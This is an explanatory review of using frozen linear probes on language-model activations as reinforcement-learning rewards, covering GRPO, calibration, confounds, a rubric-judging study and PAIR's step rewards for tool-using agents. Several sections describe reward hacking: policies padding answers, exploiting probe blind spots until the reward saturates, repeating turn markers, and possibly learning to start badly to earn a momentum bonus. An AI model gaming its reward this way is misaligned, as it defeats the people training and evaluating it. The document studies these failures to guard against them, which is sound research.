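# Fixed linear probes as reward signals in reinforcement learning of language models

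## Rewards, activations and probes: the background

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a claim in it is true, from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing that text. Researchers first built probes to study what models represent, and later to monitor models in use. More recently, some have used them in reinforcement learning, where the probe's output serves as the reward, the score that training tries to increase. Researchers fit the weights of a fixed probe before this training starts and do not change them afterwards. A fixed probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model that grades each output. It is unclear whether the probe remains a good measure after a long training run has pushed a model to score well on it.

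### How reinforcement learning uses a score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm slightly changes the policy's weights to make higher-reward rollouts more probable and lower-reward ones less probable. This cycle repeats with new rollouts over many prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a popular algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used about 144,000 maths questions.

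The algorithm has to decide what counts as a good score for a given prompt, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older method, PPO, trains another network to predict the score, typically one about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the average of its own group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

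If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update makes the first two rollouts more probable and the last two less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, unless the scorer grades the steps of an answer separately. In that case, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward.

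*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that, under this formula, adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A scorer that is uniformly too generous therefore does no harm. It only needs to put the rollouts for each prompt in the right order, with roughly the right spacing between their scores.

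Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences between scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 yield advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are larger at the extremes than in the first example, although the scores barely differ. A pass/fail check would give all four rollouts the same mark and produce no update. A probe's output is continuous, so its scores nearly always differ, and some of that difference will be noise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, but hard questions, where only one or two rollouts succeed, then carry less weight.

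### Where the score comes from

A verifier is the obvious choice when one exists. It is a program that checks an answer exactly, such as an arithmetic checker or a suite of tests for code, and it usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 developed step-by-step reasoning and error correction from such simple rewards alone. But no program can check whether a biography is accurate or advice is sound. A verifier also generally gives only one score, at the end. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that call software tools over many steps, observes that a single final score cannot separate the steps that helped from the steps that caused the failure. A verifier that checks only the final answer also gives full reward to a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

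For tasks without a verifier, developers often train a reward model. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a network, usually a language model, to predict those choices. The reward model can score any text, but it needs many human comparisons and is a second large model that must run throughout training. Human labels also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the marks are incorrect in PRM800K, a dataset in which well-trained annotators marked reasoning steps as right or wrong.

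A judge model needs no such training. It is an existing language model that developers prompt to grade another model's output, and it can look facts up if given a search tool. The drawback is mostly expense. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) studied long factual answers with about 64 checkable claims each, and a judge has to find every claim, search for evidence and reach a verdict. Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to call a judge at every step of an agent's work when training at scale, because of the fees and the delay. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the reward also inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, which training can then exploit.

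### Activations and the linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for the token, typically a few thousand numbers long, which the next layer takes as input. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector, so anything it has computed about the text so far must be somewhere in the activations to affect that prediction.

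A linear probe looks for one such thing. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A sum of zero gives a probability of one half. The classifier has a few thousand parameters, while the model whose activations it reads (the backbone) has billions. Some researchers skip σ and use the raw sum as the score. In GRPO the constant b then cancels, so only the weights affect training.

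There is fairly good evidence that linear probes can read information worth rewarding. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) fitted linear probes at each layer to recover numerical scores. The probes did poorly in the first third of the layers, but the best ones in the last third explained more than 85% of the variation. This was an easy case because the scores were in the prompt and the probes read the activations at exactly those tokens. *Right Makes Might* (2026) summarises a result closer to what a reward requires, in which Guo and colleagues found that a linear probe on hidden states predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

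Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested whether a probe could tell from a model's activations if its answer was correct. Their probe, which read the activations at the end of the response, mostly scored above 0.8 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example (here, a correct answer) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe was a small two-layer network, so a linear probe may score differently. They then zeroed the 1% of activations that the probe relied on most in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried, while zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The model seems to use this information when it reasons, although Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary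 because some of the chosen activations may simply be ones with large values.

To use a probe as a reward, researchers first collect a set of outputs and get good labels for them once, from people, a verifier or an expensive judge. They run the backbone over the outputs, store the activations, fit the probe to predict the labels, and freeze it. During reinforcement learning, the probe scores every rollout, or every step of one, without the original labeller, and its output is the reward in the GRPO formula.

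### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

All these scores are proxies, meaning that they stand in for a true objective that is hard to measure. For example, the managers of a call centre might want customers' problems solved but pay staff by the number of calls they close. At first, staff work faster and solve more problems. Then they discover that hanging up on a difficult customer also closes a call, and the number of closed calls keeps rising while fewer people get help.

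Reward hacking is earning a high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Lambert gives many examples of over-optimisation in language models. Some models learned to write long, confident-sounding answers that reward models scored highly but that were no more helpful. Others repeated rare tokens that raised the score through a quirk of the reward model's training. He distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward on both old and new prompts, but that reward is the wrong target. In one experiment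 he recounts, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

Developers have two standard defences. One is to subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. This slows the drift into strange text but doesn't make the score more accurate. The other is to keep retraining the scorer on the policy's recent outputs. *DeepSeekMath* did this because an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed. A fixed probe rules out the second defence, so the scaling laws measured for fixed scorers under optimisation are directly relevant to it.

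Prasad and colleagues argue that a probe's simplicity is a compensating strength. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many different ways, some of them absurd, whereas a very simple classifier built on the backbone's existing features has far fewer ways to fit them. This is a reasonable argument about how the probe generalises from its labels, but a weaker one about how it behaves under optimisation pressure. A linear probe rewards any text that moves the activations in the direction of its weights, for whatever reason, and reinforcement learning persistently searches for such text.

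### From a penalty to the main reward

An early use of a probe inside a reward addressed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices can end up rewarding agreement for its own sake. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to the activations of the reward model itself and subtracted its output from the reward:

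new reward = R − λS

R is the reward model's score, S is the probe's sycophancy score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. λ was chosen so that, across different answers to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as R.

The probe needed only 398 labelled examples, but the choice of examples mattered. In the first set, the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user on questions of opinion. Trained on that set alone, the probe treated all agreement as sycophancy, which would have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with known answers, and labelled a reply sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. After they added two sets of open-ended questions, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

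To test the penalty, they had a chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. GPT-4 judged how far the stated opinion changed the tone of the comments. In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so they ran each comparison in both orders. On 300 poems, selecting answers by the original score of a reward model called UltraRM made the chatbot more sycophantic, and selecting by the penalised score made it less so. To their surprise, a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

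This experiment used best-of-N sampling, not reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote up to 32 answers, and the one with the highest score was selected. Because the chatbot's weights never changed, the probe only had to rank text that the chatbot would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning updates a policy hundreds or thousands of times, and any of those updates may move it towards text that the probe scores incorrectly. Papadatos and Freedman warned that probes can be brittle.

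Work published in 2026 goes further and makes the probe the main reward in reinforcement learning. It uses two designs, which differ in whose activations the probe reads. With a live backbone, the probe reads the activations of the policy itself. PAIR, by Kim and colleagues, uses this design to reward each step of an agent's work based on the agent's own hidden states. With a frozen backbone, the probe reads the activations of an unchanging model as it processes the policy's text. RLFR, by Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this design, though its probes use attention and so are not strictly linear. The probe's weights stay fixed in both designs, but with a live backbone every update to the policy can change the activations the probe reads.

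## Fitting the probe once, from stored activations and labels

Whether the backbone is live or frozen, fitting a probe means using a set of graded outputs to compute a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, which determine what the probe later rewards.

### The procedure

Researchers first collect outputs of mixed quality, because a probe can only learn differences that appear in its examples. For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a moderately capable model write the examples in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. An expensive grader then labels each output 1 if it has the property the probe should detect and 0 if it does not.

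Next, researchers run the backbone over each output once and save the activations at one or more layers. They need a single vector per output, so they either average the activations over all tokens or use the last token's. The last token is a natural choice because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's can reflect the whole output. Saving the activations lets researchers try many layers and settings without running the backbone again.

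Fitting means finding the w and b for which p = σ(w · h + b) best matches the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which is −log p for an output labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an output labelled 0. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0, so confident errors increase the loss the most.

Suppose that each output has only two activations, and that a researcher has stored four outputs:

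| Output | Activations | Label | p at the start | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| D | (−2, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

With w = (0, 0) and b = 0, every p is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. The fitting algorithm adds to each weight the average of (label − p) × activation. For the first weight, that is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. For the second weight, the four terms cancel, as they do for b. After this step, w is (0.75, 0) and the average loss is 0.29. The second weight stays at 0 because the second activation has no relation to the labels. More steps would keep increasing the first weight without limit, because the first activation separates these examples perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

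A real probe has thousands of weights and can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so researchers hold out two sets of outputs. They use one to choose the layer and the threshold (the value of p above which they count the property as present) and the other to measure the result. All the outputs for one question have to go into the same set. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that breaking this rule had inflated earlier results on the same model.

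Finally, they freeze the probe's weights. They normally use p itself as the reward, because thresholding it into a yes/no verdict would erase most of the differences between rollouts.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score wouldn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

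A probe is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. To measure expected calibration error, researchers sort the scores into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A probe can have good calibration but a poor AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, or the reverse. For example, if 60% of answers are correct and a probe scores every answer at 0.6, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.5.

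A reward needs good ranking, and sometimes good calibration too. GRPO cancels any error that shifts or stretches all the scores in a group equally. But some rewards add up several probabilities, one for each thing a good answer should contain, and if the probe is overconfident about one kind of requirement, that requirement counts for too much in the total. Calibration also matters near the limits of the scale, where a probe that scores almost everything above 0.99 barely distinguishes one rollout from another.

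Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also warn that accuracy on stored outputs can mislead, because the reward model will be scoring new outputs from the policy.

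Calibration can also fail to carry over to new data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to predict whether a judge model's verdict was right. On the kind of data used for fitting, the calibration error for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was 0.025 with the probe and 0.131 when the judge stated its own confidence. On RewardBench, an easier set that the probes were not fitted on, the error was 0.067 with the probe and 0.045 with stated confidence. The probes' confidence was too low there because the judge was right more often than on the data used for fitting. A policy that improves during training may cause the same problem, since more of its answers will be right than when the probe was fitted.

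A probe that is well calibrated on average can still make large errors on particular kinds of answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) fitted a probe, a small transformer, to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. The probe was well calibrated overall. But some wrong solutions had been on course to succeed until a single step put the right answer out of reach, and with an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of these as at least 50% likely to be correct. A policy can easily produce such near-successes, and a reward from a probe that misses that step will reinforce them.

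A probe can get a high AUROC just by scoring answers to hard questions lower than answers to easy ones. This is useless in GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question. Kirin tested for this with a linear probe that read the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles. The probe's AUROC was 0.758 on one set of questions, but on a second set the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. When Kirin compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. This is decent evidence of a useful signal, but there were only 73 pairs.

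### What else the labels teach

Any weights that separate the 1s from the 0s lower the cross-entropy, whatever feature of the outputs they pick up. For example, if the second activation in the four stored outputs tracks length, and both correct answers happen to be long (+1) and both wrong ones short (−1), the same fitting step now gives w = (0.75, 0.5). Output C, which is wrong and short, scores 0.22. If the policy pads C until its length activation reaches 3, its score rises to 0.68, although the answer is still wrong. This probe looks excellent on the stored data, but a policy can learn to pad its answers during reinforcement learning, much as one trained on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown exploited a stylistic cue.

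von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed how strong such confounds can be. Language models usually follow instructions and usually tell the truth, so the two go together in most training data. The researchers separated them by asking, for example, for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and comparing the answer "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. They ran this test on linear probes from earlier work that were meant to detect truth, lies or deception. All but one had an AUROC below 0.5, most of them below 0.2, which means that they consistently preferred the false answer. The exception ranked answers backwards on other tests.

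More data of the same kind does not solve this. The probe with the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, had one of the worst scores, 0.032. Von Klinski and colleagues broke the link by adding examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, and the resulting probe scored 1.0 on the test. They admit that this is unsurprising, since they designed the examples to remove that confound. The same probe's score of 0.976 on a separate task, spotting falsehoods in answers written for characters such as flat-earthers, is more informative. Anyone fitting a probe this way still has to identify the confound before choosing examples to remove it.

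A simple safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that doesn't use the activations. On grade-school maths problems, Kirin obtained an AUROC of 0.687 from answer length alone and 0.731 after adding the model's token probabilities. The probe on activations scored only slightly higher, at 0.745, although combining all these inputs gave 0.797. Subhnil and colleagues found a similarly small gap between their probe, at 0.81, and a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, at 0.77 to 0.78. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a baseline built from the prompt alone, which most probing studies leave out.

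Researchers can also trace which features drive a probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words. Such a probe may be fine for filtering comments, but a policy could earn reward from it by avoiding those words while producing equally hostile text.

The grader's mistakes also introduce error, and their effect depends on whether they are random. Suppose the grader flips 10% of labels at random. With enough data, the best prediction for an answer whose true probability is p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. These predictions are less well calibrated but keep the same order, and GRPO cancels the shift and scaling. Random errors therefore mostly mean that researchers need more labels. Systematic errors are worse, because more labels from the same grader won't remove them. If the grader always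 marks confident-sounding answers too generously, the probe will partly measure how confident an answer sounds. Li and colleagues took all their labels from one model, DeepSeek-V3, and acknowledge that its biases may have passed to their probes.

### A worked case: rubric judging

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the whole procedure and then trained policies on the result. Their task was to answer science questions, each of which comes with its own rubric of about seven or eight weighted criteria, such as applying the right formula or keeping units consistent. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The answer's score is the weighted average over its criteria:

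score = Σ |weight| × p / Σ |weight|

Xie and colleagues took 1,500 questions with two answers each, one from the original dataset and one written by a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. GPT-4o gave every pair of answer and criterion a yes/no label. They used 1,000 questions to fit the probe, 200 to choose the layer and threshold, and 300 to test it. The probe read the activations of Qwen3-1.7B at the last token of the prompt, which ended by asking whether the answer met the criterion.

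They compared three ways of getting a judgement from this one model: having it write a verdict, comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and using the probe. They scored each method by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". An F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive calls that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The written verdicts scored 0.443, the Yes/No probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. Even an eight-billion-parameter model reached only 0.609 with written verdicts.

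The probe did not need many labels. Its macro-F1 was 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a small network on about 1,000 labelled samples. The network reads 256 features of a frozen model's last-token activations, and it beat most of the reward models they fine-tuned on the same data.

Macro-F1 stayed between about 0.81 and 0.84 in the second half of the network, so the choice of layer there hardly mattered. Averaging over all tokens had a larger effect, cutting the score to 0.761. But averaging was the best of the options Li and colleagues tried, so the choice of tokens is worth testing each time.

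Some of the probe's accuracy probably comes from confounds. Half of the answers were reference answers and half came from a single model, so anything that distinguishes the two sources could help predict the labels. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding answers from two other models, Mistral and OLMo, to the test set without refitting the probe. Macro-F1 fell to 0.741. The test set still contained all the original answers, so performance on the new ones alone was presumably lower. The probe still scored well above the written verdicts (0.394) and the Yes/No probabilities (0.424). In a separate test, a probe fitted on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted on medicine. They did not compare the probe with a classifier based on surface features such as length.

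### Why activations can hold a judgement that the model does not state

A model can contain a good judgement and still write a bad one. Li and colleagues found this pattern in several small models too, and attribute it to what they call semantic capacity asymmetry. Writing a sound evaluation requires planning and consistency over many tokens, while noticing that something is wrong requires much less. A small model may therefore notice a problem but fail to write a sound evaluation.

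Xu and colleagues, whose work on correctness probes came up earlier, offer an argument from reinforcement learning theory. For an ideal policy that maximises reward while keeping some randomness,

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of writing token a after text s, Q is the expected reward after writing that token, V is the expected reward before writing it, and τ sets the amount of randomness. A model that chooses tokens well must therefore compute something about how each token affects its chance of success. This argument is only suggestive, and Xu and colleagues present it as motivation rather than proof. Real models are not ideal policies, and the formula requires the model to represent the difference between Q and V, whereas a correctness probe predicts the overall chance of success.

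Neither argument quite fits the Yes/No result, which did not require the model to write anything. A language model computes the score of each possible next word as a weighted sum of its final activations. The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" is therefore also a weighted sum of those activations, which makes the Yes/No method a linear probe whose weights come from the model's original training. Xie and colleagues' fitted probe scored 0.833 when it read the final layer. The two methods used nearly the same vector and differed mainly in their weights and in the threshold, which the researchers tuned for the probe and left at even odds for Yes/No. The final activations contained the information, but the model's own boundary between "Yes" and "No" differed from GPT-4o's.

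The errors support this reading. The small model was usually too lenient when it was wrong: it wrongly accepted 33.7% of criteria, often because an answer mentioned the right topic without doing what the criterion required, and wrongly rejected only 4.2%. The probe could learn a stricter standard from thousands of GPT-4o's labels, while the other two methods had none. When Xie and colleagues used the same labels to fine-tune the small model to write verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap. On their other dataset, which has general questions and a fixed rubric format, the fine-tuned model's verdicts were slightly more accurate than the original model's probe (0.902 against 0.875).

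So the comparison of 0.835 with 0.443 overstates how much evaluative information was in the model's activations but missing from its output. Part of the difference comes from training on the labels, and part may come from shallow cues. A probe on the first of the 28 layers scored 0.738, and activations that early can reflect little more than which words are present. But later layers added about ten points, and the probe still scored well above the fine-tuned verdicts on science questions, so the activations seem to contain a fair amount of real evaluation.

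### Using the probe to train a policy

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted new probes of the same design on 500 labelled answers. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote four answers to each of 1,600 science questions per pass through the data, and GRPO updated it using the probe's scores. The backbone was a separate frozen model. They repeated the run with different judges, keeping everything else the same, and after 800 updates GPT-4o scored each policy's answers to 100 reserved questions.

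| Judge used as the reward | Macro-F1 on stored answers | Final score from GPT-4o | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

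Every judge produced a large improvement. The 1.7B probe scored highest and took about a tenth of the judging time of the 8B model's written verdicts. Its lead of 0.643 to 0.594 is much less certain than its gain over the starting model, because the intervals overlap heavily and the configuration lists only one random seed. The safer conclusion is that the small probe was about as good a reward as the larger judge.

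GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels and also graded the final policies. If GPT-4o is biased towards a certain kind of answer, the probe could have learned to reward that bias, and GPT-4o would then have scored the result as an improvement. To check for this, Xie and colleagues had members of the research team compare answers from the starting model and the 1.7B-probe policy without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy in 72 cases out of 100 and the starting model in 6. GPT-5 also relabelled 100 stored answers, and its agreement with GPT-4o was a macro-F1 of 0.853. That is only slightly higher than the probe's own 0.835, so the probe may be about as accurate as these labels allow.

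These checks make it unlikely that the improvement is an illusion. They provide less evidence about how the probe compares with other rewards, because the human comparison did not include the policy trained on the 8B judge's verdicts, and GPT-5 did not grade the final policies.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test because its answers are fixed. The policy trained on the 1.7B probe improved from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers. This suggests that the policy learned more than how to get high scores from GPT-4o, although the gain is small compared with the near-tripling of its rubric score.

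There were signs of reward hacking. In a sample of 32 rollouts at the end of training, the 1.7B probe gave an average reward of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.643 on the reserved questions. For the 8B model's written verdicts, the equivalent figures were 0.706 and 0.594. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the policy had apparently found answers that the probe overrated. Xie and colleagues report GPT-4o's score only before training and after 800 updates, so their results don't show whether this had become over-optimisation. GPT-4o's score could still have been rising after 800 updates or could already have passed its peak.

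The 8B probe failed more clearly. It was the most accurate judge on stored answers but trained the worst policy. By the end, it gave every sampled rollout a reward above 0.95, averaging 1.000, while GPT-4o scored the policy at 0.506. One of the policy's answers repeated the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the rewards had become too similar to guide training, which fits the theory of Razin and colleagues. The standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts was just 0.0005. GRPO normally divides by this standard deviation, so the policy may have been trained on magnified noise.

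## Step rewards read from the policy's own activations

Kim and colleagues designed PAIR to score each step a tool-using agent takes toward an answer, whereas Xie and colleagues' probes graded finished answers. PAIR's probes read from the live policy, so they can reuse activations it computed while writing the step, and scoring takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The probes' output is the whole reward, so training requires no check of the final answer.

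Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two sets of tasks, GTA and ToolBench. At each step, the policy wrote a short thought and a tool call, then received the tool's response. GTA has 229 tasks, typically two to eight steps long, that combine tools such as text recognition and search. ToolBench covers more than 16,000 web services, and the researchers sampled 1,000 of its tasks.

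### How an earlier mistake misleads a probe

Suppose an agent has to convert the total on a receipt into euros, but misreads 40 dollars as 400. At the next step it could convert 400 dollars, which is consistent with what it has written, or it could reread the receipt and convert 40, which corrects the mistake but contradicts the earlier text. Kim and colleagues call the text before a step its prefix, and call the prefix contaminated if it contains an error. A policy makes many errors while it explores, so a step reward will often have to score steps with contaminated prefixes.

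To measure the effect, they took recorded solutions with at least three steps and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one randomly chosen step before the last to include a plausible mistake: a faulty inference, a misused tool, a misread response or reliance on outdated information. Every other step stayed the same. The probes then scored the last step in both the original and the altered version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the prefix. GTA provided 183 pairs for fitting and 46 for testing, and ToolBench provided 800 and 200.

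Some of the linear probes took hidden states as input, such as the last token's activations. Others used statistics about attention weights, which determine how much information the model draws from each earlier token. Each layer has several attention heads with their own weights. For each head, the probe received the largest weight, the spread of the weights, and the shares that fell on the prefix and on the current step. The hidden-state probes were more accurate on clean prefixes, but their accuracy dropped far more on contaminated ones.

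Kim and colleagues attribute this to next-token training, which rewards a model for tracking what fits the text so far. The model's activations therefore mostly reflect whether a step is consistent with the prefix. A consistent step is usually also correct when the prefix has no errors, but after an error it may be incorrect.

In a diagnostic set built to test this explanation, half of the steps continue smoothly from the prefix but are wrong, and the other half are repairs, which are right but clash with the prefix. All three hidden-state probes had an AUROC at or below 0.5, so they either could not tell the two apart or scored the wrong steps higher. Used as a reward, such a probe would teach an agent to persist in its mistakes. The attention probe had an AUROC well above 0.5, and a probe that read both hidden states and attention scored close to the attention probe.

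The diagnostic result is less clear than it looks because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the set. In the main text, every prefix is contaminated, but in the appendix only the repairs follow contaminated prefixes and the wrong steps follow clean ones. If the appendix is right, a probe could score below 0.5 just by marking down any step whose prefix contains an error, and the test would show little about repairs.

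The probes were also fitted only on clean prefixes, where consistency and correctness go together. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same kind of confound in lie detectors and removed it by adding examples that separated the two properties. Without a comparison to a hidden-state probe fitted on both clean and contaminated prefixes, one can't tell whether the activations lack the information or the probe couldn't learn it from clean prefixes alone.

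Accuracy also fell as the mistake got further back. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes classified about 85–90% of steps correctly when the mistake was in the previous step, but only 60–68% when it was seven or more steps back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the mistaken account becomes more entrenched as the model writes more. But distant mistakes occur only in long tasks, which may be harder to judge anyway. The attention probes' accuracy fell less steeply on the same tasks, which is better evidence that probes on the two kinds of input fail differently.

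### Two logistic probes in sequence

PAIR combines the two kinds of input. Its first stage is an ordinary linear probe on the last token's hidden state, h:

s₁ = σ(w₁ · h + b₁)

The second stage is another logistic classifier. It takes the attention statistics, a, together with the first stage's score:

s₂ = σ(w₂ · a + v s₁ + b₂)

Kim and colleagues fitted the second stage on a mixture of clean and contaminated prefixes and froze both stages before reinforcement learning. The vector a contains four statistics for every head in every layer, or about 3,000 numbers for this model. On GTA they had only 366 solutions for fitting, counting both versions, so they strongly penalized large weights. Most of the statistics were redundant. On ToolBench, the share of attention on the prefix alone gave an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.824 for all four.

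The paper describes the second stage as leaving s₁ alone on clean prefixes and correcting it on contaminated ones. The formula can do this only to a limited extent because the weight v is the same for every step. A wrong step that fits the prefix always gets the same credit for its high s₁, and the attention terms have to outweigh that credit. It is also unclear what s₁ measures, because the first stage was trained only on clean data according to the main text, but on the mixture according to the appendix.

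The correction transferred to kinds of mistake left out of its training data. Leaving one of the four kinds out of the second stage's training data lowered AUROC on that kind by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032. But GPT-4o-mini inserted all of these mistakes into solutions that otherwise stayed the same, so the later tool responses still matched the original, correct step. When a real agent calls the wrong tool, it gets the wrong response, and everything after can change. The second stage may have partly learned to detect mismatches between a step and the responses that follow, which are rarer in an agent's own errors.

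### The momentum reward

Using s₂ directly as the reward worked fairly well, with success rates of 0.230 on GTA and 0.415 on ToolBench. But rollouts for the same prompt tended to get similar scores, and the differences shrank during training, which gave GRPO little training signal.

Kim and colleagues made two changes. First, they softened extreme scores:

s̃ = σ(logit(s₂) / 2), limited to the range from 0.05 to 0.95

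Here logit is the inverse of σ. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so the gap between them grows from 0.09 to 0.16. The upper limit can remove all variance within a group, since every raw score above about 0.997 becomes exactly 0.95, although they state that the limits guarantee some variance.

Second, they added a bonus for doing better than the earlier steps of the same rollout, and an equivalent penalty for doing worse:

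r = σ(logit(s̃) + 5 (s̃ − m))

In this formula m is the average softened score of the earlier steps. The first step has no earlier steps, so its reward is just s̃. Some made-up rollouts of four steps show the effect:

| Rollout | Softened scores | Total score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.96 |
| Declining | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.07 |
| Steady | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.80 |
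| Poor start | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.93 |

The improving and declining rollouts have the same total raw score, but their momentum rewards clearly differ. The rollout with a poor start, however, earns more than the steady one, although none of its steps scored higher. This is because a bad first step lowers the average that later steps are compared with. If later rewards count towards the first step's advantage, as in DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO, a policy could learn to start badly. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

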